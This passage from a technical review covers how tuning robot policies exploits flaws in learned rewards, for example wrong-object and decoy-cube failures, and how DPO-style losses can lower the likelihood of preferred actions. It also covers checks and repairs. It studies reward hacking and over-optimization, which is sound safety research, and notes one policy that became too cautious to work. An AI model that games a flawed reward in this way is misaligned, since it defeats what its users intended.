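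This is a little surprising, because Liang and colleagues trained Robometer to give no credit for the wrong task, and it matched unseen videos to their instructions better than the models they compared it with. A likely reason is that the wrong tasks came from randomly drawn pairs of videos, which seldom show the same action on two neighboring objects. A model can therefore usually tell the tasks apart without working out which object the instruction means. Luo and colleagues recommend adding pairs that differ only in the object to the training data.

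### Outcomes that compete with each other

In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can take the place of any other run, so it makes sense to compare it with the average of all runs. This doesn't hold in Luo and colleagues' second task, where the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The base policy learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy, and it chooses a cube mainly by position. A run that stacks the decoy therefore usually replaces one that would have stacked the target, so the relevant comparison is between those two outcomes.

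With a decoy of nearly the same red, Robometer's average scores for the base policy's stacks were as follows.

| Cube on the block | Taken from the first position | Taken from the second position |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Decoy | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Taking the cube from the second position added 0.15 to 0.18 to the score, while choosing the correct cube added only 0.03 to 0.06. Tuning should therefore teach the robot to take whatever is in the second position. Before training, Luo and colleagues wrote down their prediction that decoy stacks would increase if the decoy was in the second position but not if the target was there. They also expected no increase in a third arrangement, where the decoy was again in the second position but was blue in half of the practice runs. Robometer scored stacks of the blue cube very low, and the policy uses the same rule to choose a cube for both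 colors.

All three predictions were correct. In the arrangement flagged in advance, decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% of runs. In the other two, decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero, and task success reached 88% and 84%. Training on true success removed the decoy stacks in every arrangement.

The rule can also mislead, as this case shows. With the target in the second position, decoy stacks averaged 0.52 and all runs averaged 0.34, so the drawer version of the rule would have raised a false alarm. Anyone applying the rule needs to know which outcomes the policy trades off against each other, which takes some study of the base policy.

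### When success falls as well

In the experiments so far, tuning was weak enough that success kept rising. Stronger tuning can make success fall, because as β shrinks, the policy increasingly favors the outcome with the highest learned reward, even if that outcome is wrong.

The second base policy makes a convenient illustration, because Robometer gave its wrong-object failures an average of 0.70 and its successes 0.63. Suppose, as a simplification, that every run scores exactly the average for its outcome. The remaining failures then get about 0.13, and the closed form gives these shares, in rounded figures:

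| β | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 23% | 17% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 30% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 46% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 59% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| 0.025 | 8% | 92% | 0% |

While the success rate is rising, wrong-object failures also become more common, because both outcomes replace other kinds of failure. Once those other failures run out, wrong-object failures can increase only by replacing successes, and the success rate falls below where it started. The same rise and fall is known from language models.

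Luo and colleagues observed the fall in experiments that left the policy's weights alone. Since a diffusion policy's behavior depends on its starting noise, they fixed 24 noise sequences and trained only a small selector that chooses among them, with the denoising network frozen. Adding up five training runs on the drawer task, with 224 test runs in all:

| Selector | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
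|---|---|---|
| Uniform choice, before training | 43 | 41 |
| Trained on Robometer | 15 | 187 |
| Trained on true completion | 173 | not summed here |

The missing entry is only ten runs. The same frozen network could open the correct drawer in 77% of runs or the wrong one in 83%, depending only on which reward had trained the selector. Over-optimization evidently doesn't require a change to the policy's weights or a loss of skill, since the network would open the middle drawer again if the selector were replaced. Freezing the base policy is a sound way to protect its skills, but it doesn't correct a reward that favors the wrong use of them.

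The outcome depended heavily on the reward model and the scene. The selector experiments covered 29 settings across both tasks, two reward models and two training algorithms. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of them. With Robometer, these failures increased in all five drawer settings but in none of the five with a blue decoy cube. With LIV, an older model that scores how well the final image matches the instruction, they increased in none of six drawer settings but in all four with the blue decoy. The closed form predicted these differences well. In the 26 settings where Luo and colleagues could apply it, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success.

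Liang and colleagues had already found a related failure on a real robot. They tuned π0 by training a second network to choose its input noise. On a single-stage task, success rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer as the reward and to 55% with RoboReward. They say RoboReward did worse because it often gave its top score to unrelated behavior, such as picking up the wrong object, which ended the run early and reinforced the mistake. Robometer has the same weakness on the drawer task. Liang and colleagues' published recipe ends a run once the success probability passes 0.6. In the selector experiments, 89% of wrong-object failures passed that threshold, compared with 73% of real successes.

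### A check before training

Since the rule uses only the base policy's runs, engineers can apply it before they tune anything. Luo and colleagues describe four steps:

1. Run the base policy once on the test conditions.
2. Label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, from the simulator's state or by watching the video.
3. Score every run with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the runs they compete with. If it is higher, expect tuning to produce more of them.

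This check took 120 to 512 runs in their experiments, compared with 5,040 practice runs for a single training run. It was right in all nine studies where they tuned the full network, and they made seven of those predictions beforehand. It would also have given a warning on the real robot. On videos of the base policy's 120 trials, Robometer scored wrong-object failures at 0.59, successes at 0.34 and all trials at 0.10.

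The quantity in step 4 of the check also tracked the measured change in wrong-object failures better than the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures did. Across the drawer settings with the selector, their correlations with that change were 0.80 and 0.10, respectively.

Nine out of nine is a good record, but it comes from one research group and two tasks. The main practical weakness is step 2, because someone has to think of a failure before labeling it. A policy might also fail in a way that the base policy almost never does, leaving few or no runs to average. Each stacking prediction already rested on only 23 to 47 decoy stacks.

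### Taking away the undeserved score

If the check raises a warning, the reward has to change. Scoring each run with both the real instruction and one naming the other drawer, then using the difference, doesn't work because the models don't distinguish between the drawers. The difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes about four times out of five.

A classifier trained on true outcomes worked much better. Luo and colleagues fitted a simple one to 384 labeled runs and used its output as the reward for the second base policy. Success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-object failures did not increase. Multiplying Robometer's score by the classifier's output gave practically the same result, so Robometer added nothing measurable to the classifier. But like any success reward, the classifier needs separate labels for each task.

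Their other repair needs a simulator but no labels. After each run, they moved every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, rendered the eight frames again and scored them with Robometer. If a run had opened only the upper drawer, the new frames showed that drawer in its original position, leaving nothing to reward. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61.

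Tuning on this reward raised success in the drawer task by 14.1 points and barely changed the rate of wrong-object failures, matching the results of training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where tuning on Robometer had the worst effect, the policies no longer built decoy stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the Franka arm, the policies tuned this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, less than half as often as the ordinary Robometer policies, and succeeded about as often.

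In one control experiment, rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help. In another, giving no reward whenever another object had moved by more than 1 mm was worse than no tuning, with successes falling from 88 to 25 out of 512. Nearly every successful run nudges another drawer a little, so this rule withheld the reward from nearly all of them.

Because the repair puts the other objects back, it also removes any sign that the robot disturbed them, a drawback that these tasks don't reveal. If the robot knocked over a glass on the way to the drawer, the new frames would show the glass standing. A user who cares about such disturbances would need a separate signal for them. It is also unclear what to reset for a preference about style, such as moving slowly or folding a shirt a certain way, where the fault is in how the robot handles the correct object.

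### Other errors that tuning can exploit

Wrong-object failures are one kind of false positive, a failed run that the reward model scores as a success. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, found a simpler kind when they used a general vision-language model as a success detector. In a simulated task where a robot arm fits a nut onto a peg, the model often classified the task as complete before the nut was in place. A policy trained on those classifications collected increasing reward but never completed the task.

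Gumbsch and colleagues address this by rewriting the instruction. A second vision-language model is given examples of the mistakes and proposes a more exact wording, such as a description of the finished scene. The method keeps whichever wording leads to the fewest errors on a few demonstrations. With the original wording for a task of moving a can, the method produced false positives on 26.1% of the unfinished clips and recognized every finished one. With the new wording, it produced no false positives but recognized only 68.8% of the finished clips. They chose this trade-off deliberately, weighting false positives a hundred times more heavily than missed successes. Their reasoning, which fits the drawer results, is that a missed success slows learning, while a false positive trains the policy toward the wrong goal. Policies trained with the new wordings did better in simulation, and on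 a real robot putting a lid on a pot, success was 20% higher than with the original wording after about 100 runs.

The zero is limited evidence because it comes from the same clips that the method used to choose the wording. Those clips were also all cut from successful demonstrations, so none showed the robot handling the wrong object.

A stricter threshold makes the same trade with less effort. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to pick out successful runs for the policy to imitate. When the model answered only yes or no, it accepted 8 of 18 failed runs. They therefore counted a run as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which removed many false positives. A stricter threshold would not have helped with the drawers, where Robometer scored the wrong-object failures about as high as the successes.

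Lee and colleagues found that reward models with a smaller average error led to more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83 across three simulated tasks. Their RoboReward-8B had the smallest error of 22 models on their benchmark, 0.665 of a grade on a five-grade scale. They also tuned policies on a real robot, using rewards from either RoboReward-8B or a person who rewarded each success. Success at moving a toy monkey rose from 5% to 50% with RoboReward-8B and to 75% with the person. Success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80% with RoboReward-8B and to 90% with the person. With 20 trials each, the gap on the drawer task is two trials.

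These results are consistent with those of Luo and colleagues, who also saw success rise with RoboReward-8B. Average error predicts average success reasonably well, but it poorly predicts a particular kind of failure. The most accurate model on the benchmark still increased wrong-object failures by 11.6 points. Its errors are also uneven, averaging about 1.4 grades on one of the benchmark's datasets, from a two-armed robot, which is twice the overall figure. In an example from Liang and colleagues, RoboReward kept giving high progress scores after a robot dropped a marker on the way to a pen holder.

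The wording of the instruction can also cause errors. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) scored 2,390 real robot runs under several paraphrases of the same instruction. When the paraphrase described the desired end state instead of the action, or the reverse, 61% of runs received both a failing grade (1 or 2) and a passing grade (4 or 5) from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared with 30% from GPT-5.1 and 16% from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two RoboReward models were more consistent, at 9% and 11%. Larger models were not reliably better.

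To test whether this affects decisions, Jeung and colleagues had each model choose the best of 20 runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had nearly the same average error, but the more consistent the model was, the better the run it chose. They did not tune a policy on these scores. The instruction usually stays the same during tuning, so the policy would learn whatever errors come with the chosen wording, and the contradictions would not appear as noise.

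A model can also give steady scores across paraphrases because its score depends little on the instruction, in which case the score will stay the same even when the instruction names a different drawer. RoboReward-8B was among the steadiest models in the paraphrase test, but it was also one of the two that failed to distinguish "top" from "middle". A useful test would include both paraphrases that should leave the score unchanged and substitutions that should change it.

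## When a direct preference loss makes good actions less likely

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model, so it avoids reward-model errors such as confusing two drawers. But it can damage a policy even when every label is correct, because the loss can keep falling while the preferred and rejected actions in a pair both become less likely.

This is possible because the loss depends only on the gap between the two actions. In an invented example, the policy chooses among three movements, A, B and C. A person has preferred A to B, and nobody has compared C with either.

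| Policy | A: preferred | B: rejected | C: never compared | DPO loss (β = 1) | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Tuned, version 1 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Tuned, version 2 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 1.15 |

Both tuned versions make A ten times as likely as B, so they have the same loss. Version 1 is what the person wanted. Version 2 chooses A only a quarter as often as the base policy did, and usually makes a movement that nobody judged.

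In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the probability of preferred responses during such training "likelihood displacement". It is harmless if the responses that gain probability are just as good, but they may be worse. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, to answer a single prompt with "No" rather than "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs. "Yes" was among the answers that gained the most probability.

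### Why both probabilities tend to fall

The table shows only that this outcome is possible under DPO. It tends to happen when the two actions in a pair are alike. Each training step pushes the preferred action's probability up and the rejected action's down, so the effects on whatever they have in common cancel, and training amplifies the difference between them. Razin and colleagues found the strongest displacement on pairs that the model represents similarly internally. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses' log-probabilities in a language model. The two gradients pointed in broadly the same direction for 71.4% of test pairs, so a step that makes the rejected response less likely usually makes the preferred one less likely too.

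Robot actions are continuous, which makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose a base policy chooses how far to push a block to the right, and its choices follow a bell curve centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 1 cm. People always prefer a 1 cm push to the right over a 1 cm push to the left, and training can only move the curve's center.

| Center of the tuned policy | Likelihood of the preferred push, relative to base | Likelihood of the rejected push, relative to base | DPO loss (β = 1) |
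|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 1 cm | 1.65 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 2 cm | 1 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 4 cm | 0.018 | 0.000006 | 0.0003 |

The preferred push is most likely when the center is at 1 cm, but the loss keeps falling as the center moves past that point. Disagreement among the labels would stop this movement. If the push to the right won only 90% of comparisons, the center would settle at 1.1 cm with β = 1 and at 11 cm with β = 0.1, because a smaller β requires a larger gap to fit the same labels.

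After training on one pair, the policy acts as if farther right is always better. Sometimes that is correct. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that a fall in both probabilities can be desirable when the best response is missing from the data and the model generalizes in the right direction. If the user would like a 4 cm push even more, DPO has found an improvement that imitation would have missed, but the pair contains no evidence about whether the user would.

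### What an unfamiliar action does to a robot

Song and colleagues treat a language model's whole response as a single action, which is reasonable because the next state is just the text so far. A robot's next state depends on the physical world. If the robot pushes too far, the block may end up somewhere that no demonstration visited. The policy is then in a situation it never trained on, so another error is more likely. The preference data don't help, because their pairs come from recorded situations.

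*NeurRAFT* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes the same problem in motion planners that predict one waypoint at a time, where errors can accumulate over the path. Its planner generates the whole path together with a fixed start and goal, which limits accumulated errors within a plan. But a policy that reacts to objects it has moved can't determine the whole course of events in advance.

### Denoising error in place of likelihood

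For a diffusion policy, DPO needs a substitute for the missing likelihood formula. The usual one is the policy's own training error. Take a recorded sequence A, add known random noise, let the network estimate that noise, and measure the squared error:

e(A) = average of ‖true noise − estimated noise‖².

The average runs over noise levels and random draws. A low error means that the policy treats the sequence as familiar, so it counts as likely. *Diffusion-DPO*, a method for image models, puts these errors into the DPO loss. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) summarizes how it gets there: it splits the log-likelihood of the denoising path into steps, bounds the resulting loss from above, and replaces each step's log-likelihood with the standard denoising error. The result is

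loss = −E[ log σ( −β { [e_tuned(A) − e_base(A)] − [e_tuned(B) − e_base(B)] } ) ].

Training lowers this loss by reducing the error on A or by increasing the error on B. Pretraining has already reduced the error on A, which can't fall below zero, while the error on B has no upper limit. The easy way to lower the loss is therefore to make the network worse at denoising B. Since the same network denoises A, it may get worse at that too.

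*Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) reports that when an image model is tuned to preferences, penalizing the rejected image too strongly can also degrade the preferred one. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) reports that DPO on a flow-matching image model often led to collapse. The remedy was to add the ordinary training error on both the preferred and the rejected images to the loss, so that neither error could grow unchecked.

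### Adding forward KL to a diffusion policy

In September 2024, Shan and colleagues applied a similar remedy to robots in a method they call FKPD. With e for the tuned policy's error and ē for its average error over the original dataset, their loss is

FKPD loss = −E[ log σ( −ρ [ e(A) − e(B) + β ē − b ] ) ].

Here ρ sets how sharply the loss responds to the gap, β is the penalty weight (μ in their paper), and b is a constant that keeps the sigmoid in its nearly straight middle range. They moved the penalty inside the sigmoid to put it on the same scale as the preference term, which makes β easier to choose.

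This loss doesn't include the base policy's errors because Shan and colleagues derive the preference term from an objective that rewards preferred behavior and variety without reference to the base policy. The only restraint is β ē, the continued imitation term that stands in for forward KL.

The rejected segments in their experiments come from that same dataset. If training makes the network much worse at denoising rejected segments, ē also rises, so the penalty helps preserve denoising of both the preferred and rejected segments in each pair. But it also keeps the policy imitating behavior that the user rejected, which is a real drawback when the user dislikes something that most of the demonstrations contain.

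The method needs the original data, or at least a good sample of it, so someone who has only the weights of a pretrained policy can't compute ē. Samples from the base policy could replace the data, since Shan and colleagues already treat the data and the base policy as interchangeable, but generating them would still require a suitable set of situations to sample in.

The exact loss averages over the policy's own denoising paths, which are hard to compute, so Shan and colleagues also approximate these with paths made by adding noise to the recorded actions. They justify this by saying that the base policy has converged and that the penalty keeps the tuned policy close to it. The substitute for likelihood is therefore least reliable once the policy has drifted, which is when an accurate measure would be most useful.

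### Does the reference term only shift the sigmoid?

Shan and colleagues argue that the reverse KL in *Diffusion-DPO* does little to restrain the policy. The base policy's errors enter the loss only through e_base(A) − e_base(B), which stays fixed for each pair during training. They say this difference shifts the input to the sigmoid but does not directly control the tuned policy's errors, which can rise on both preferred and rejected segments.

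This is consistent with the derivation of DPO, which starts from an objective with an explicit reverse KL penalty, because the comparisons in the data don't connect all the available actions. If they did, the loss would fix all the actions' relative probabilities, and since probabilities must add up to one, they couldn't all fall together. In the three-movement example, if people also preferred A to C, version 2 would have a loss of 2.9 on that pair and version 1 a loss of 0.5, so the total loss would no longer be the same for both.

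*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) reaches the same diagnosis. It splits the complete DPO loss, which averages over all possible responses, into a part that follows the preferences and a part that restrains the policy. It traces the failure to the version used in practice, which is computed from a limited sample of pairs. In a related result, Song and colleagues prove that DPO can end with infinite reverse KL unless the data cover every response the policy might move to.

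Shan and colleagues are right about the loss that people train with, but their argument doesn't extend to reverse KL in general. The penalty that Chen and colleagues used on the block-pushing robot contains the tuned policy's own denoising steps, and training can reduce it directly. Song and colleagues propose HyPO, which trains on recorded pairs with DPO and estimates reverse KL from fresh, unlabeled samples of the current policy. On a summarization task, HyPO produced better summaries than DPO, as judged by GPT-4, and stayed closer to the base model.

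HyPO needs no new labels, which suits robots. A diffusion policy could produce the fresh samples at recorded states without moving the arm, but the penalty would then not cover any new states that the tuned policy reaches. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses unlabeled samples in the same way, but cautions that limiting reverse KL does not guarantee a limit on how much more likely any single response becomes. A rare action can become many times more common with little increase in KL.

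Shan and colleagues illustrate their argument with a small two-dimensional example. They first trained a diffusion model to produce points in several round clusters, then tuned it on preference pairs with each kind of KL. A script built the pairs from a reward that increased toward the upper right. With reverse KL, many points landed outside the original clusters, where the reward was fairly high. With forward KL, the points moved toward higher rewards but mostly stayed within the clusters.

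The illustration shows that, in practice, continued imitation keeps the samples where the data are. It doesn't show that the *Diffusion-DPO* loss failed to apply reverse KL, because a small β would carry the points out of their clusters even if training solved the intended objective exactly. For a bell curve and a reward that rises steadily in one direction, the exact reverse KL solution moves the whole curve in that direction by the variance times the slope of the reward, divided by β.

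### The comparison on simulated robots

The main test covers six simulated tasks, three manipulation tasks from the Meta-World benchmark and three with walking robots. The numbers below show the relative change since the start of tuning, measured by success rate for the manipulation tasks and by return for the walking robots, so +50% means one and a half times the starting value. "Neither" uses the preference term alone.

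| Task | Forward KL (FKPD) | Reverse KL (*Diffusion-DPO*) | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Open | +40.0% | +21.7% | −42.1% |
| Drawer Open | +47.2% | +6.9% | −73.7% |
| Button Press | +58.6% | +60.9% | −100.0% |
| Walker2d | +75.4% | −88.7% | −95.1% |
| Hopper | +64.8% | −33.9% | −98.4% |
| HalfCheetah | +14.9% | −45.3% | −100.6% |

FKPD improved the policy on all six tasks and did best on five. On Button Press, the two kinds of KL performed about equally, with a spread of roughly 21 points either way. The relative figures make some changes look larger than they are. In Shan and colleagues' main results, FKPD reached 91.3% on Drawer Open. If the comparison used the same policies, success on that task started at about 62% and ended at about 66% with reverse KL and 16% with neither kind of KL. On Button Press, a gain of nearly 60% would be a rise from about 21% to 33%.

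The last two columns suggest that the reference term matters even though it is a fixed shift. Adding it turned a severe drop in performance into a small gain on Drawer Open and complete failure into success on par with FKPD's on Button Press, though it barely helped on Walker2d. The shift can have this effect because it determines when training stops pushing on a pair. Without it, the loss requires the preferred segment to be the more likely one, so training pushes long and hard on pairs that the base policy ranked the other way. With it, the gap between the segments is measured relative to the base policy, so every pair starts at zero and the push fades as the gap grows.

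Shan and colleagues also tracked denoising errors during tuning on Drawer Open and Walker2d. With no KL term, the policy got better at ranking preferred segments above rejected ones, but its errors on both kinds of segment rose sharply. The errors also rose noticeably with reverse KL, but stayed close to their starting values with forward KL. The rising errors are a direct measurement of likelihood displacement in a robot policy. This displacement did not always ruin task performance, since the reverse KL policy still improved slightly on Drawer Open.

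The experiment is best read as a comparison between *Diffusion-DPO* and preference training with continued imitation. It did not include an explicit reverse KL penalty computed on fresh samples, so it doesn't show which direction of KL is better. The policies received the robot's state as numbers instead of camera images, each learned a single task, and scripts supplied the preferences. Those preferences favored doing the task well, whereas a user who wants a different style may ask for something that conflicts with the original data.

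### Limiting both sides of the pair

By 2026, the problem had appeared in large vision-language-action models (VLAs). *FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tuned π0 and its successor π0.5 on a real two-armed robot. Both models produce actions by flow matching, so the method uses the flow-matching training error instead of the denoising error.

This method's preference pairs come from corrections. When the operator sees the robot making a mistake, the robot rewinds to a point just before it, and the operator uses the earlier camera image to put the objects back. The operator then steers the robot through the right movement. The failed attempt becomes the rejected example and the correction the preferred one. The two paths soon diverge, so most states on the failed path have no matching correction. The method fills the gap with a smooth curve from the failed path back to the corrected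 one.

The loss scores each action by how much tuning has reduced its error:

r(A) = (β/2) · [e_base(A) − e_tuned(A)].

To the usual DPO term, −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), it adds a proximal regularizer for each of the two actions:

−½ [log σ(r) + log σ(−r)].

This term is smallest at r = 0 and grows symmetrically on either side. It therefore counteracts both a drop in the preferred action's likelihood and an unbounded rise in the rejected action's error. If the two scores could vary freely, the combined loss would be lowest at about +0.76 for the preferred action and −0.76 for the rejected one. Plain DPO has no finite minimum when the labels always agree. The full loss, RPRO, also includes a term for imitating the preferred actions.

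Wu and colleagues tested each part by tuning a policy for one round on a single task, packing cosmetics. The second column shows results for starting positions in areas the original training never covered.

| Loss | Success, familiar positions | Success, new positions |
|---|---|---|
| Full loss (RPRO) | 94% | 91% |
| Without imitation | 88% | 81% |
| Imitation alone | 90% | 75% |
| DPO and imitation | 87% | 70% |
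| DPO alone | 13% | 5% |

During DPO training, the score of the preferred action fell below zero, eventually reaching around −100, while the gap between it and the rejected action's score stayed positive. The policy had become less likely to produce the human's correction, and even less likely to repeat the mistake. Wu and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the labels correctly ranked the corrections above the mistakes. The problem was that the loss depends only on the gap, so it allowed both scores to fall.

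The fourth row is more surprising because adding DPO to imitation gave slightly lower success than imitation alone. The rejected examples therefore brought no visible benefit until the regularizer was added. The imitation term kept the preferred action's score high but didn't limit the rejected action's score, which diverged. FKPD imitates the whole dataset, including the rejected segments, which may be why its simpler constraint was enough. Razin and colleagues also found limits to imitation in language models. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals of unsafe requests reduced its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, and removing the pairs with the most similar responses prevented this better than adding an imitation term.

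A separate comparison covered four tasks and both VLAs over three rounds of corrections. The full method succeeded in 92% to 99% of runs. The whole-trajectory version of DPO from *GRAPE*, which Wu and colleagues say has the same weakness in its loss, still reached 87% to 95%, so a loss that permits collapse doesn't always produce it. Wu and colleagues point out that comparing whole trajectories gives a weaker signal at each step, which might also make the loss less destructive. The evidence for severe collapse under plain DPO comes from one task on one robot.

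### Lowering a cost without losing the task

The same combination of DPO and imitation can make an existing policy safer. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) starts with policies that earn high rewards on simulated control tasks but often break a safety rule. Each violation adds to a running cost. The preference data for each task consist of 100 low-cost runs and 20 high-cost ones.

DPO needs two actions for the same state, but a recorded run has only one action per state. PREFINE samples the second from the policy being trained. If the run was safe, PREFINE treats the recorded action as preferred and the sampled one as rejected, and it reverses these labels if the run was unsafe. An extra loss term, weighted by λ, trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions from safe runs.

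Sampling from the current policy partly fixes the problem in the three-movement example. If the policy drifts toward movement C at a safe state, C is soon sampled as a rejected action, and training makes it less likely. At unsafe states the effect is reversed, because whatever the policy does counts as preferred, however strange. The labels may also be wrong, treating a safe sampled action as unsafe or an unsafe one as safe. Verma and colleagues rely on the imitation term to keep the samples reasonable and limit the damage from wrong labels.

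The table gives four of their twelve tasks. A cost below 1 counts as safe.

| Task | Reward, before → after | Cost, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.93 → 0.93 | 8.04 → 0.13 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.99 → 0.86 | 8.01 → 0.15 |
| Hopper | 0.93 → 0.66 | 8.24 → 0.33 |
| Ball Run | 0.95 → 0.41 | 3.88 → 0.41 |

Verma and colleagues' method works well as a safety adjustment, but it lowers the reward. Averaged over all twelve tasks, the cost fell from 5.65 to 0.36 and the reward from 0.87 to 0.65. The cost ended below the limit on eleven of the tasks. Verma and colleagues say that the method retains expert-level performance, but that is true only of Ant and a few other tasks. Some of the lost reward may be unavoidable, because running too fast increases both reward and cost.

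Without the imitation term, the reward dropped sharply within the first 10,000 training steps, while the safety cost ended up even lower than with the full method. The policy had become too cautious to do its task, but an evaluation that measured only safety would have ranked it above the full method.

### Stabilizing DPO over several rounds

Displacement has more chances to build up when a policy is tuned repeatedly. *PrefPI* uses DPO as a baseline and collects new pairs from the current policy in every round. The *Diffusion-DPO* loss was unstable when applied directly. Training could lower the loss by increasing the error on the rejected runs without reducing the error on the preferred ones.

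The main repair is a cap. Write Δ⁺ for the reduction in error on the preferred sample and Δ⁻ for the increase in error on the rejected one, both measured against a reference policy. The loss becomes

−E[ log σ( β [Δ⁺ + min(Δ⁻, κ)] ) ] + λ · (penalty on any part of Δ⁻ above κ),

with κ = 0.02, and with β and λ both set to 1. Once the error on the rejected sample has risen by 0.02, raising it further earns nothing and incurs a penalty. From then on, the only way to improve the loss is to get better at the preferred sample.

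The baseline also keeps recent preferred and rejected runs in separate buffers, limits the size of each update and averages the network's weights over training. Together these changes made it much more stable. The appendix includes no tests of the individual changes, so the cap's own contribution is unknown.

Each new round uses the previous round's policy as its reference. This lets the policy keep changing, but the cap limits only the change within one round, so small increases in error can add up across rounds relative to the original base policy. Wu and colleagues update their reference in the same way, but they also mix some of the original demonstrations into every batch, which keeps pulling the policy back toward them.

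In the three *PrefPI* tasks that required behavior well outside the starting policy's range, DPO moved the robot in the desired direction, but consistently less far than the main method did. Some of that shortfall could come from the cap that keeps DPO stable, since it limits the push away from rejected behavior, which is one of the ways DPO reaches actions that the data don't contain.

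## Loss of skills outside the tuned behavior

In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested fairly directly whether tuning makes a policy worse at things the new data do not cover. They tuned OpenVLA on human corrections made in altered scenes, then ran it in the original scenes again.

All three tasks were simulated. In one, the robot had to fit a square part over a stick, and the altered scene put the stick in random positions. The altered block-stacking scene had a gray background instead of a white one, and the altered assembly scene had blocks with a wooden texture instead of red ones. A person watched the robot in each altered scene and took over when it had trouble. Tuning used 20 of these runs and 20 demonstrations from the original scene.

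Two of the methods Xia and colleagues compared, DAgger and Sirius, imitate the recorded actions, and Sirius gives the corrections extra weight. TPO is the whole-trajectory preference loss from *GRAPE*. KTO, originally a method for language models, learns from single actions marked good or bad. Xia and colleagues built their own method, HAPO, on KTO.

| Method | Square part | Stacking | Assembly | Mean, original scenes | Mean, altered scenes |
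|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 28% | 46% | 44% | 39.3% | 21.3% |
| DAgger | 16% | 46% | 30% | 30.7% | 22.7% |
| Sirius | 18% | 48% | 18% | 28.0% | 18.7% |
| DPO | 20% | 50% | 30% | 33.3% | 14.0% |
| TPO | 30% | 36% | 40% | 35.3% | 19.3% |
| KTO | 30% | 46% | 42% | 39.3% | 24.0% |
| HAPO | 34% | 62% | 40% | 45.3% | 28.0% |

The methods that lost the most skill gained almost nothing from tuning, so learning something new does not explain their losses. Sirius and DPO ended below the base policy in both kinds of scene.

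The differences in the table are less certain than they look. The percentages are all even numbers, which is consistent with 50 trials per task, or 150 trials for each mean. With that many trials, chance alone would produce a gap as large as six points, such as HAPO's improvement over the base policy or DPO's decline, almost three times in ten. The gap between HAPO and either imitation method is much clearer. Chance would produce one that large less than one time in a hundred, though this estimate ignores variation between training runs.

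The test is also mild. Half of the tuning runs came from the original scenes, so the policy kept practicing under the conditions of the retest. The corrections also did not conflict with the old behavior, since the robot should stack blocks the same way on any background, whereas a user's preference for stacking them differently would. The DPO row differs from the others in its data as well as its loss, because its rejected actions were the base policy's own predictions with random noise added, while TPO, KTO and HAPO learned from real mistakes.

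### HAPO's loss and its moving reference

HAPO needs no pairs. It marks the ten actions before each human takeover as undesirable and all other actions, including the corrections, as desirable. Each action a, given the observation o, gets the score

r(a) = log[tuned(a|o) / reference(a|o)],

and training maximizes the average of

λ_D · σ(r(a) − z) for desirable actions and λ_U · σ(z − r(a)) for undesirable ones, with z = KL(tuned || reference).

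The divergence z is the average score of the tuned policy's own actions. A desirable action therefore counts as a success only if it has gained more probability than the policy's actions have on average. Unlike DPO's loss, this one scores each action separately, so it always penalizes a fall in the probability of a desirable action.

Xia and colleagues describe z as a penalty that keeps the policy near the reference, but the formula only partly supports this description. A larger z lowers the value of desirable actions but raises the value of undesirable ones, so z works more like a moving threshold than like the fixed penalty on divergence in the standard objective.

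In VLAs that output tokens, two neighboring tokens can stand for almost the same movement, but the token probabilities don't reflect this similarity. HAPO uses the weights λ_D and λ_U to account for it. It decodes the predicted movement, measures its distance from the recorded one, and gives more weight to desirable actions that are far from the prediction and undesirable actions that are close to it.

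Like the DPO baseline in *PrefPI*, HAPO takes the current policy as its new reference at the start of each round, so the divergence does not include drift from earlier rounds. Suppose a policy's actions follow a bell curve and each round moves its center by half a standard deviation in the same direction. The divergence from the current reference is 0.125 in every round, but after ten rounds the center has moved five standard deviations and the divergence from the original base policy is 12.5. The retention test above used a single batch of corrections, so it did not measure this accumulation.

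DPO, TPO, KTO and HAPO all have a reference in the loss, but the means for DPO and TPO still fell, so a reference alone was not enough to prevent a drop. KTO and HAPO, the only methods whose means didn't fall, also share the threshold z.

### Why studies disagree about forgetting

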